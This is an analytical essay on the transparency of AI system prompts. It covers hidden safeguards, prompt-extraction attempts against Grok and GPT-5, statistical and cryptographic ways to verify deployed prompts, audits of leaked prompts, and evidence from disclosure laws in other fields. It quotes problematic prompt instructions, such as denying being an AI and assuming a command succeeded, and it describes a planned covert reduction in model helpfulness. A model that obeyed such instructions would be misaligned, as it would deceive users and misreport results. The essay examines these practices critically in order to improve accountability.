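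Anthropic adds some text in the middle of conversations. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's page for that model, names six reminders that Claude may receive, for example when a program detects a certain kind of request. They include a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, which Anthropic attaches to the user's message. Anthropic promises that reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions, but the page doesn't include their wording. The prompt also says that people who choose a Fable model sometimes get an answer from Opus 5 because a safeguard has redirected their question. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions on average. To see the prompt behind such an answer, those people would need to read the one for Opus 5 instead of the one for the model they picked.

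According to a passage from the Fable 5 system card that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic planned in June 2026 to make the model less effective, without any visible sign, when users asked for help building frontier language models. For other risky subjects, users could see when a safeguard had switched them to a different model. The hidden safeguards would use methods "such as prompt modification", steering vectors (which alter the numbers inside a model as it writes) and a light form of fine-tuning.

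Anthropic had at least announced this, though in a long technical document. After a very hostile reaction, it replaced the hidden safeguards with visible ones within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Under the original plan, the published prompt could have been correct for nearly everyone but wrong for the few people whose requests triggered the safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from the case that companies should take guarantees about what happens while a model is running as seriously as their model specifications. That seems right for prompts too, since a promise about the usual prompt is of little use to someone who unknowingly received a different one.

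The dated history did record a later change in the safety measures listed. On October 30, 2026, the Opus 5 prompt described Fable 5.1 as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November 9 entry, which describes Fable 5.2, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have withdrawn the third measure or just stopped listing it. The history doesn't show which, but it gives outsiders a date and a specific question to ask the company.

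### Why an extracted prompt is weak evidence

An outsider who suspects that a company is running a different prompt may try to get the text from the product, but the result can be hard to interpret. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, describes an attempt by an anonymous subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that spent longer on each question and required a $300-a-month subscription. When the subscriber asked for the system prompt, the model took more than a minute and a half to reply that it couldn't show it. The subscriber asked whether this was because the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, and the model answered yes. Sometimes it began to print the text and then stopped.

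This looked like a reversal by xAI, whose co-founder had said the company didn't protect its prompts. Willison then added two updates. Grok's prompt uses markup tags that the website might have failed to display, in which case the text was there but invisible. And the prompt another user had obtained from Grok 4 Heavy might have been ordinary Grok 4's, which Heavy could have found by searching the internet. Willison couldn't tell whether this had happened, because xAI didn't show how Heavy produced its answers. The "yes" is also weak evidence, because the subscriber had suggested the explanation.

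A model can omit lines from its prompt, invent them, or recite genuine text that was never there. The *AI Safety Index* describes a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character that somebody extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic. The company had used it in training, and the model was reproducing it from its weights. Without that confirmation, a reader could easily have mistaken the document for part of the system prompt or for an invention.

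A company that wants to protect its prompt can also install software that detects a leak and replaces the answer with one written under a dummy prompt. Willison trusted the prompt he got for ChatGPT's study mode because several attempts gave identical results. That is a sensible check against invention, since a model is unlikely to invent the same page twice, but a dummy prompt might also yield the same text every time.

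A model's behaviour is sometimes better evidence of a hidden system prompt than the text it produces when asked to repeat one. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without including it in his request, and got the right answer even when he added his own system prompt. A model can't learn today's date from its training data, so OpenAI must have been inserting some text of its own. Another programmer, Tommy Hughes, had extracted what looked like the whole hidden prompt, including a setting of 3 out of 10 for how wordy answers should be. Willison thought this copy was probably accurate but couldn't reproduce the extraction, so Hughes's copy is the evidence for everything in the prompt except the date.

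### Testing a product's answers

Outsiders can also test a published prompt without extracting the one in use. Suppose the shop publishes a neutral prompt and names the model it uses, but a journalist suspects that the assistant has extra instructions. The journalist can run the same model with the published prompt, then ask this copy and the shop's assistant the same question many times, starting a new conversation each time. If both use the same prompt and settings, their answers should differ only by chance.

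The journalist then counts how many answers contain a particular phrase, such as "built to last". Suppose 6 of 62 answers from the copy contain it, and 19 of 62 from the shop's assistant. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the journalist uses a computer to divide all 124 answers at random into two groups of 62, thousands of times, and record the difference between the groups each time. Fewer than 1 in 100 random divisions produce a gap as large as the real one, so chance is a poor explanation. This method, called a permutation test, also works on whole answers if software first converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning.

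The number of answers the journalist needs depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the phrase appears in 10 percent of answers under the published prompt and 30 percent in the real product. The journalist accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A standard formula for the number of answers per side is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

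Here 0.2 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. An outsider can collect 62 answers from each side in an afternoon. But if the instruction raises the rate only from 10 to 12 percent, the formula gives about 3,800 answers per side. A small bias can matter a lot to a shop with a million customers and still be hard for an outsider to detect.

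An instruction that applies only to rare questions is even harder to detect. If one query in 10,000 triggers it, the chance that n random queries all miss it is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 queries. Sending that many, one every 30 seconds, day and night, would take more than ten days. Even then, a tester could easily overlook one odd answer among 30,000.

Random questions are therefore the wrong way to look for an instruction like WhatsApp's about regulators. A tester who already suspects such an instruction can ask a few dozen times about deleting an account from a lost phone. Leaks, complaints and whistleblowers are useful partly because they suggest what to ask. The hidden safeguards that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 would have affected specialised technical requests, so a test with everyday questions would have missed them.

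When a test does find a difference, it doesn't identify the cause. *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a blog post from a software vendor, examines a method some customers use to check whether a reseller has swapped an expensive model for a cheap one. They repeat simple questions and compare the pattern of answers with the model's known "fingerprint". The vendor ran 5,660 requests to find out whether a hidden system prompt could distort the results, using the real prompts of two coding tools, 3,252 and 6,651 tokens long. A hidden prompt could raise the measured difference between answer patterns to 0.46, on a scale where 0 means identical patterns. The vendor would normally attribute a difference of that size to a different model.

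Hidden prompts leave measurable traces, but these can look the same as the effects of a change in the model's weights, in search results, or in the setting that controls how random its answers are. If the journalist in the example gets a significant result, the shop may have added a line about Alder to the prompt, or its supplier may have updated the model overnight. The journalist should alternate between the two sides so that both get questions on the same days, and should use several measures chosen beforehand. With 20 unrelated measures at the 5 percent level, about one false alarm is likely even if nothing differs.

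An honest company could also fail the test. Anyone who compares the Claude app with an API copy running the published prompt may find differences, because Anthropic openly uses other blocks of text when memory or search is on. A fair test has to use the one configuration that the published text covers, but Anthropic specifies only that search is off in it. Passing is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the tester found no difference with those questions and that number of samples, so the shop could pass despite a hidden line that applies only in December.

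### Change logs that a company can't quietly rewrite

A good change log addresses a different worry, that a company will alter its account of the past. For example, the shop might add the Alder line in May and, after a complaint in June, falsely claim to have disclosed it in March.

To prevent this, software records each edit with its date, the product it applies to and who approved it. It then calculates a hash of the entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash. If the shop later inserts the Alder line into the March entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in April. The shop also signs each entry with a secret key, so it can't later deny having written it.

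The shop could still recalculate the entire chain and sign it again, so outsiders need to keep copies, or at least the latest hash. Git, the system behind xAI's repository, links entries by hashes in this way, and other GitHub users had made 358 copies of the repository by October 2025. But whoever creates a Git entry can choose its date. Willison openly backdates entries in his archive of Claude's prompts to match Anthropic's history, and a company could backdate its own entries dishonestly. A trustworthy date has to come from somebody else, such as an independent service that records when it received each hash.

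None of this needs special equipment, and prompts take up very little storage. A company can also do this with prompts it keeps confidential by publishing only the hash and later showing the text to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. For short prompts, the company should add random characters before hashing, or outsiders could find the text by guessing.

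Even a perfect log contains only what someone puts in it. Willison noted in July 2025 that xAI updated its repository by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes something similar for the whole life of a model. Small programs report events as they occur to a store where entries can be added but not changed. Prompts, search indexes and tool descriptions are all versioned, and the log records who changed them.

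The proposal's example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model and prompt were in use in that channel on that day, whether anybody had made an emergency fix, and who had approved it. In many companies this information is spread over code records, configuration files and emails. The proposed log would keep it in one place, along with the reasons for each decision. It would be more useful to a court or regulator than to the public, since the bank would own it and investigators would have to get access to it.

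Ojewale and colleagues have written software for this and expect it to add little work. Choosing where to make the record is harder. A log of the prompt file would have missed the instructions that other software added to Grok's input in July 2025. To catch them, xAI would have had to record the complete text at the last step before the model, and remove or encrypt customers' messages. Even then, the company could record one prompt and run another, because it controls the software that writes the log. The signed entry would be clear proof of a lie only if somebody found out about the other prompt.

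### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation removes some of the need to trust the company. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with a protected mode in which the chip can report what software it has loaded. To attest a published prompt, the shop would release the program that assembles the assistant's input, including the prompt. The check would then go as follows:

1. The server loads the program in the protected mode, and the chip calculates a hash of it.
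2. A customer's app sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip returns the hash and the random number, signed with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The app checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the public program, and sends the customer's question only if they match.

The random number prevents the server from replaying an old report. The signed reply must also identify the encrypted connection. Otherwise, the shop could have one server pass the check while a different one answers the customer. If every step works, the customer knows that the server had loaded this program with this prompt at the time of the conversation. Neither a public log nor any number of sample answers can show that.

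Attestation requires much more than a log does. The shop needs suitable chips for every server that handles the text before it reaches the model, and for the model itself if customers want to know which weights it uses. It has to release enough of its code for outsiders to calculate the same hash, and repeat the process with every edit. A shop that rents its model can't do this alone. It can attest the text that leaves its own server, but the model's maker may add instructions afterwards, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. The maker would have to attest its servers too.

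Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protected modes. Somebody has to read the released program, because a program with a hidden instruction still has a valid hash. If the program fetches text while it is running, attestation confirms only that it fetched the text as the code describes. For example, the shop's stock search could put the Alder at the top of every list, and the attested assistant would pass that list to the model along with a neutral prompt that matched the published one.

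## Audits of prompt texts and surveys of users

Most companies keep their system prompts secret, so researchers who want to compare many products have to use leaked copies. Lin and colleagues did this in July 2026 for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance (AISPA), the audit behind their proposal for confidential review. The project's website is called the System Prompt Index.

The 88 prompts came from six GitHub collections of leaked or publicly released texts. Thirty-seven belonged to general chatbots, 25 to coding assistants, and the rest to agents, search tools and specialised applications. Lin and colleagues describe these as 88 products, but they often count successive versions of one chatbot as separate products. Six versions each of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok account for 18 of the 88.

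### How the auditors scored a prompt

The auditors looked for instructions on eight subjects, and connected each subject to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

- telling users that they are talking to an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools, such as checking a command before running it
- respect for users' choices, without manipulation
- refusing dangerous requests
- protecting users from harm, for example by directing them to professional help
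- fairness and neutrality

They worked through the prompts more or less sentence by sentence. They skipped sentences that the product needs to function, such as instructions for saving a note to memory, and scored other relevant sentences +1 for protecting users or −1 for working against them. A sentence about both privacy and manipulation counted as two entries.

Scoring took three rounds. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once for every subject and proposed sentences and scores, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then accepted, rejected or corrected these proposals, and could add sentences that Claude had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the results together. They kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

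"NEVER lie or make things up" and "Safety rules always take precedence over user requests" counted as protective. Problematic examples included "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant", an instruction to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully" when a command produces no visible output, and the chatbot's first-person statement "I never close a conversation with my answer."

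### Results, trend and ranking

Of the 88 prompts, 87 (98.9 percent) contained at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9 percent) had at least one on each of the eight subjects. Fourteen of those 21 were for general chatbots. Over 90 percent of prompts had protective instructions on truthfulness and on users' choices, compared with about 60 percent on privacy and on dangerous requests.

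Thirty-four prompts (38.6 percent) contained at least one problematic instruction. The most common kind, in 18.2 percent of prompts, concerned users' choices. Many of these were in prompts for coding assistants and agents, which were instructed to carry out their plans without asking the user first.

The experts set aside another 29 sentences as a grey area. One of them, "Never end or suggest ending the conversation", is hard to distinguish from the one about never closing a conversation, which they labelled problematic. The grey sentences produced 44 entries, so a less strict rule than unanimity could have raised the number of problematic entries from 74 to as many as 118.

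Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts are becoming more protective, but protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3 or less because the rest of the text grew faster. Some of the measured growth may come from people extracting more complete copies of the prompts.

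The share of prompts with a problematic instruction was 67 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 19 percent in the third and 29 percent in the fourth. The audit covers 84 prompts over five periods, about 17 each on average, so a ten-point difference may be only two prompts. The drop from 67 percent is too large to be explained by a few prompts, but the mix of products may also have changed.

Anthropic ranked first, with an average of 62.3 protective entries per prompt and 0.1 problematic ones. Amazon followed with 42.0 protective entries, then Cline, a coding assistant, with 39.5. Venice was the only company whose prompts had more problematic entries than protective ones, an average of 3.0 against 2.0. Among the main chatbots, protective entries rose from 26 to 81 for Claude, from 25 to 83 for ChatGPT and from 5 to 21 for Grok. Grok's problematic entries fell from 6 in Grok 2 to none in Grok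 4, then rose to 2 in Grok 4.2.

### What the scores can and can't support

AISPA scores the text of prompts, and a model may not behave as its prompt says. Grok 4's prompt had no problematic entries, but the model still looked up Elon Musk's opinions. Anthropic probably lowered Claude Code's AISPA score when it cut most of the prompt, but the cut may not have made users any less safe.

Counting instructions also favours long prompts. AISPA's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while a version in another collection has 237,000 because it includes full tool definitions. The 81 protective entries work out at about 0.8 per thousand characters of AISPA's copy, which is lower than the average for any period in the audit's trend. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 prompt files from 62 companies and used software to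 count mentions of harmful subjects. Anthropic's files contained 6,192 mentions and OpenAI's 1,042, but the rates per 10,000 words were closer, at 69.0 and 37.0. xAI's files had only 241 mentions, but their rate of 65.7 was close to Anthropic's.

A mention isn't necessarily a safeguard, because the software also counts sentences that permit something. Dividing the number of mentions by the prompt's length doesn't measure protection either, since one clear sentence about suicide may be enough, and a company shouldn't lose marks for adding a long description of its search tool. Suppose the kitchenware shop's prompt contains 40 protective instructions and the line about Alder kettles. AISPA's auditors would probably score the Alder line −1, since the assistant would work well without it. The shop would still rank near the top of the table, even though the Alder line is the only one that matters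 to someone shopping for a kettle.

Another problem with the ranking is that a Claude model made the first selection and Anthropic, which makes Claude, came first. The labelling instructions included the company and product name with each prompt, so they showed Claude which prompts were Anthropic's. People reviewed everything Claude proposed, but reviewers tend to start from what they are shown and could easily have missed a problematic sentence that Claude left out. ChatGPT's latest version in the audit scored slightly higher than Claude's, 83 to 81, which is some evidence against a strong bias. Lin and colleagues could test for bias by removing the names and repeating the first round with models from several companies.

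The evidence that the annotators agreed with each other is weak. Before starting, all six labelled the same 20 sentences, with pairwise agreement of 0.933, and then worked separately on different prompts. Protective entries make up 97 percent of the final total, so two people who assigned plus and minus scores at random in that proportion would agree about 94 percent of the time. If 0.933 is a simple rate of agreement, it may be a poor measure of how well the annotators recognised the rare problematic cases. Some labels are also debatable. "Do what has been asked; nothing more, nothing less" counts as protecting users' choices, but a programmer may have written it only to stop the model from adding unwanted code.

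The size of the audit is unclear. The abstract refers to 3,249 instructions, but the body reports 2,420 entries from 1,818 separate texts. Including the grey area raises the number of entries only to 2,464. The larger number might be the proposals that went into human review, which would mean reviewers rejected about a quarter of them, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. It doesn't directly affect the percentages, because they are based on the 88 prompts.

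The accuracy of the texts is uncertain, as it usually is with extracted prompts. Lin and colleagues looked for a second copy of each prompt in another collection and found one for 50 of the 88. Only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70 percent, partly because the copies covered different dates or left out tools. For the other 38 prompts, the audit relies on the collectors' assurance that they had checked the texts. Despite these problems, the findings that almost every prompt contains some protection and that a substantial minority contain something objectionable probably hold, but the order of the companies may not be reliable.

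### What an audit could do with authentic prompts

Publishing prompts would improve audits most if companies published the whole prompt stack. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked copies for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked copy contained at least 76 percent of the published text's five-word sequences, so the leaked copies mostly add to the published text rather than replace it.

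Safety instructions made up 34.5 percent of the published texts but 8.9 percent of the leaked ones, while the share of material on tools was 17.1 percent in the published texts and 57.2 percent in the leaked ones. These shares are rough, because the software that sorted the text was right in only 35 of 48 test cases. Still, someone who reads only the published prompts will get the impression that Anthropic's instructions are mostly about safety and values, when the model apparently receives far more about using tools.

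Authentic, dated prompts would also make trends more trustworthy. In Anthropic's official prompt history for Claude Sonnet, the company added or removed an average of 1,319 words per release. In a chain of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period, the figure is 15,049 words per step. Much of the difference probably comes from what the collectors captured each time, and anyone using the leaked chain would think Anthropic rewrote its prompts far more than its official history shows.

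With a complete public record, auditors could include products whose prompts nobody has extracted. Other researchers could repeat the scoring, and a company could publicly dispute a particular label. The audit would also give testers a list of instructions to test. For example, to test the instruction to assume that a command succeeded, a tester could give the coding tool a hundred commands that fail silently, with and without the instruction, and count how often it wrongly reports success. The tester could then rank instructions by how much harm they do, which counting sentences cannot show.

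### What users said they wanted

Lin and colleagues support their case for transparency with a survey from *Who Controls the Conversation?*, which Neumann and colleagues presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 adults from 19 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All the participants spoke fluent English and had used a chatbot before. More than half lived in the UK or the US, and about 78 percent used AI at least several times a week.

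The researchers first sorted 1,309 prompts by subject so that they could show participants real examples. The survey explained what system prompts are, showed extracts from Anthropic's and xAI's, and asked about benefits, risks, disclosure and control. Participants could also see mock-ups of a chat window with information about the prompt in different places. Of the participants, 43 percent already knew that system prompts existed and 45 percent had suspected it.

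When users were asked whether they wanted insight into system prompts, 67.9 percent said yes, 21.1 percent said it depended on the situation and 11 percent said no. Those who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, or wanted to find out why a chatbot had refused a harmless request. Lin and colleagues count both groups when they write that nearly 90 percent of users "demand greater transparency", which overstates the views of people who wanted it only sometimes.

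Participants could tick as many of ten reasons as they liked, and ticked about five on average. Trust was the most popular, at 74 percent. Just over 60 percent wanted to learn what the AI can do, and a similar share wanted to learn what it isn't allowed to do. The paper describes trust as the central reason for over 70 percent of users, but ticking a reason didn't mean it was a participant's main one.

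More than half of the participants saw no personal reason to oppose disclosure. But when the survey listed general objections, 73 percent agreed that attackers might exploit a public prompt and 57 percent that people might misuse it. Most still wanted disclosure. One participant accepted that transparency might be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

Participants agreed much less on what companies should disclose. The complete prompt was the most popular format, at 27.0 percent, followed by a summary of it at 22.8 percent. People preferred the full text in a settings menu and a summary at the start of a new chat. Disclosure at first use of a product was chosen by 59.8 percent, while system updates and the settings menu were each chosen by 54.6 percent. A web page of old prompts, which is roughly what Anthropic offers, meets only part of this demand. Most people would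 have to know about the page and visit it, while many participants wanted the product to show them the information.

Participants who wanted information on particular subjects most often chose legal and safety rules or the quality of answers. They chose tools and technical operation least often, at 7.6 percent of choices. But in the collection of prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined, software classified 58 percent of the words as material on tools. A summary written to suit these participants would leave out the part of the prompt stack where the shop could most easily hide its preference for Alder.

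Most participants (78.9 percent) also wanted to influence the system prompt, but only 8.3 percent wanted to edit it freely. More wanted to set preferences (20.2 percent), pick from ready-made options (14.7 percent) or have the prompt adapt automatically (13.8 percent). "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI," one participant wrote. Of those who wanted to influence the prompt, 46.5 percent would use the settings menu to do so.

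Existing style settings and custom instructions only partly satisfy this wish, because they add text to the prompt and leave the company's instructions in place. A customer who can choose a more formal tone still can't see or remove the line about kettles. This kind of control also wouldn't make a company accountable.

### Wanting a prompt and reading one

The survey measured what people said they wanted after spending part of a 40-minute study learning about system prompts. They could support disclosure without giving anything up or reading a prompt of several thousand words. A better test would put a link to the real prompt inside a popular chatbot and measure how many people opened it, how long they kept it open and whether they did anything differently afterwards. If prompts resemble online contracts, very few people will open the link. The survey's answers could still be sincere, because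 people can reasonably want a document to be public so that somebody else can check it.

The people known to read system prompts are mostly specialists and enthusiasts. Researchers have sorted and scored hundreds of prompts, and reporters at the New York Times tested Grok's old ones. Willison had written 57 posts tagged "system-prompts" by April 2026, though some are about prompts that people write for their own projects. A single attentive reader can find a discrepancy, as Willison did when he noticed that Grok's published prompts lacked a sentence xAI had blamed.

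Developers also read other companies' prompts and sometimes reuse them. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. The two assistants introduce themselves with the same sentence, apart from the name. Cline's code is public, so anyone could copy its prompt without a leak. Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant also share a lot of prompt text, but it is unclear from the overlap who borrowed from whom, or whether both used a common source.

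The best available evidence on the number of hobbyists is the popularity of the leak collections on GitHub. Users can give a collection a star, which works like a bookmark. Neumann and colleagues recorded the stars in July 2025, and Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, a page that follows one of the collections and lists similar ones, gives the numbers for the end of October 2026:

| Collection | Stars, July 2025 | Stars, October 2026 |
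|---|---|---|
| x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools | 65,900 | 144,400 |
| asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks | 7,500 | 70,500 |
| elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S | 7,300 | 51,600 |
| jujumilk3/leaked-system-prompts | 11,500 | 15,000 |
| LouisShark/chatgpt_system_prompt | 9,400 | 10,800 |

These numbers are very high for GitHub. Star History's *x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools* ranked the largest collection 66th on the site in October 2026, while xAI's official repository of Grok prompts had about 4,400 stars. The gap shows that publishing a prompt on GitHub doesn't automatically attract the audience that leaked prompts have. It doesn't prove that people prefer leaks, because the collections cover dozens of products and the official repository covers only one.

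Stars are a poor measure of readership, however. One person can star all five collections, many people star things they never open, and others read without leaving a star. Stars also come in bursts. The second-largest collection gained 6,618 stars in the 61 days to October 30, and 2,501 of them came in five days in mid-September. Trendshift lists 22 contributors to that collection, which has 70,500 stars. Some users do examine the texts, including one on X who compared the prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. A company that publishes its prompts could give a better estimate of readership by reporting how many people visit the page and how many open an older version.

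A few expert readers may be enough for well-known chatbots if those readers have an audience, but the kitchenware shop's prompt would probably have no readers. The first round of AISPA suggests that a model could partly solve this by reading thousands of prompts and picking out suspicious sentences for a person to check. A consumer-protection official could use one to search every online shop's published prompt for instructions to favour certain brands, though it would miss any instructions that a shop had moved out of the prompt.

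## What research on disclosure in other fields found

The United States has required food companies to label their ingredients accurately since 1906, and it later required disclosure about company accounts, factory pollution, drinking water and much else. Economists have measured how some of the organisations covered by these rules behaved afterwards. Their studies show when disclosure has changed conduct and what tends to go wrong, though they don't involve chatbots.

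### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency at Harvard, wanted to know why some disclosure laws work and others achieve nothing. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compare eight American disclosure policies and describe the "action cycle" that a successful one sets off:

1. The law requires a company to disclose something.
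2. The company publishes the information.
3. People who could use the information notice it and understand it.
4. They act differently, for instance by buying from someone else.
5. The company notices and works out why.
6. The company changes its product or its conduct.

The kitchenware shop could publish its prompt without anything changing. For publication to have an effect, a customer has to find the page, notice the line about Alder kettles and mind it enough to buy a kettle elsewhere. The shop then has to notice the lost sale and connect it with the line, though a rival's discount would explain it equally well. Fung and colleagues describe the same difficulty for food companies, which may blame a competitor's advertising for falling cereal sales when shoppers actually want less sugar.

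Their main conclusion is that information has to become "embedded" in the routines of both the people who disclose it and the people who use it. People use information if they think it is worth having, can understand it, and get it when and where they make the decision. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three requirements. A school's report card often fails the third, because it usually isn't in the estate agent's office where parents are choosing a house, and a prompt on GitHub has the same problem. Information also does little for people who have no choice. Labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little effect, partly because workers couldn't easily change jobs or conditions.

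A chatbot company can delete a sentence from its system prompt in minutes, whereas carmakers need three or four years to redesign a car and so can't respond quickly when buyers avoid models that tend to roll over. If publishing prompts doesn't lead companies to change them, it will probably be because too few people react.

A law can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues describe a shopper who uses the nutrition label to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which does not reduce the risk of heart disease. Similarly, a customer who reads the line about Alder might move to a shop whose prompt is neutral but whose model learned from old sales chats to favour Alder. The first shop would lose a sale, but the customer would still get equally bad advice.

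Disclosure laws sometimes change what companies do before any information is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the government first published their emissions. AI Futures hopes that publishing prompts will have a similar deterrent effect. But some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly more toxic, and others only changed how they estimated their emissions. The law seems to have produced real improvement but also shifted some of the problem to areas it didn't cover, which is what critics of prompt disclosure fear.

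Disclosure of medical errors failed at several points. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states made hospitals disclose serious errors, but according to Fung and colleagues, these requirements had not worked by 2004. Telling an error from bad luck can take a long investigation, and often the only witnesses are the people who made the mistake. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctor or family instead, and many couldn't choose their hospital anyway.

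Fung, Graham and Weil later extended the comparison to eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and judged that disclosure policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. They added that a policy has to keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes.

### Exposure without consequences

The political scientist Jonathan Fox studied public institutions, where people often can't respond to bad news by switching to another provider. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), he distinguishes two kinds of transparency and two kinds of accountability. Transparency is "opaque" if the published information doesn't reveal how an institution actually behaves, and "clear" if it does. Accountability is "soft" if the institution only has to answer for its conduct, and "hard" if somebody can also impose sanctions. Bovens wouldn't count the soft kind as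 accountability.

Fox argues that clear transparency doesn't automatically lead to either kind of accountability, because exposure works through shame and some institutions don't respond to it. In July 2025, xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect while people all over the world were watching its prompts, which fits this worry. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability* similarly argues that government data is likely to produce accountability only if it gets publicity and citizens have some political means of acting on it.

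A published prompt is hard to place in Fox's scheme because it is clear about what the company told the model to do but opaque about what the chatbot does. The instructions alone may be enough to embarrass the shop over the line about Alder.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display in their windows the A, B or C grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change from January 1998 was that customers could see the results.

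Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales-tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the cards were introduced. Cities in the county could choose whether to make the cards compulsory, and did so at different times, which helped separate the effect of the cards from that of the television report. The researchers could match inspections with revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, revenue didn't respond to hygiene scores. With the cards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B, and the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5 percent.

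Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous now that a bad grade could ruin a restaurant. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at how many people went to hospital with illnesses caused by food. They used two comparisons, one with the rest of California and one with digestive illnesses that don't come from food. In simplified form, the calculation is:

effect = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California)

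The changes are in logarithms, so the result for compulsory cards, −0.22, corresponds to a fall of about 20 percent (1 − e^(−0.22)).

This became one of the most influential findings in the field. Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out, and Fung and his co-authors used Los Angeles as their model of a successful policy. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) was the first paper to re-examine the data. It also found that officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates it identified about adopting grades.

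Ho and colleagues found the problem while designing a trial of restaurant grades for Seattle. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and saw that food-related admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, well before the cards. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California, and admissions fell across the region as it subsided. Comparing Los Angeles with all of California therefore made part of this decline look like an effect of the cards. To check, they applied the original method to other southern Californian counties as if those counties had introduced grades, and found nearly identical "effects".

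They also found a fault in the statistical model, which assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California and removed this assumption, the effect disappeared.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion but accept part of the criticism. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. The cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example because restaurant chains raised their standards everywhere, but that couldn't explain a decline that began in 1994.

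The reanalysis leaves open whether grades prevent illness. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues explain that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so a careful test could miss even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. But without the hospital data, there is less reason to rule out that scores rose because inspectors were generous. Los Angeles is still good evidence that customers respond to a simple, well-placed grade, but it is weaker evidence that kitchens got cleaner.

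Later research on the review site Yelp also found that customers respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp displayed San Francisco's scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. An alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city's scores already existed, but Yelp showed them to people who were choosing where to eat.

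### Water reports that arrived by post

Most households can't switch water suppliers the way they can avoid a dirty restaurant. Even so, amendments to the US Safe Drinking Water Act required suppliers to give customers an annual report on water quality, starting in 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to send the report to customers directly, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice.

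Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that requiring larger suppliers to mail water-quality reports to customers reduced those suppliers' violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 percent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

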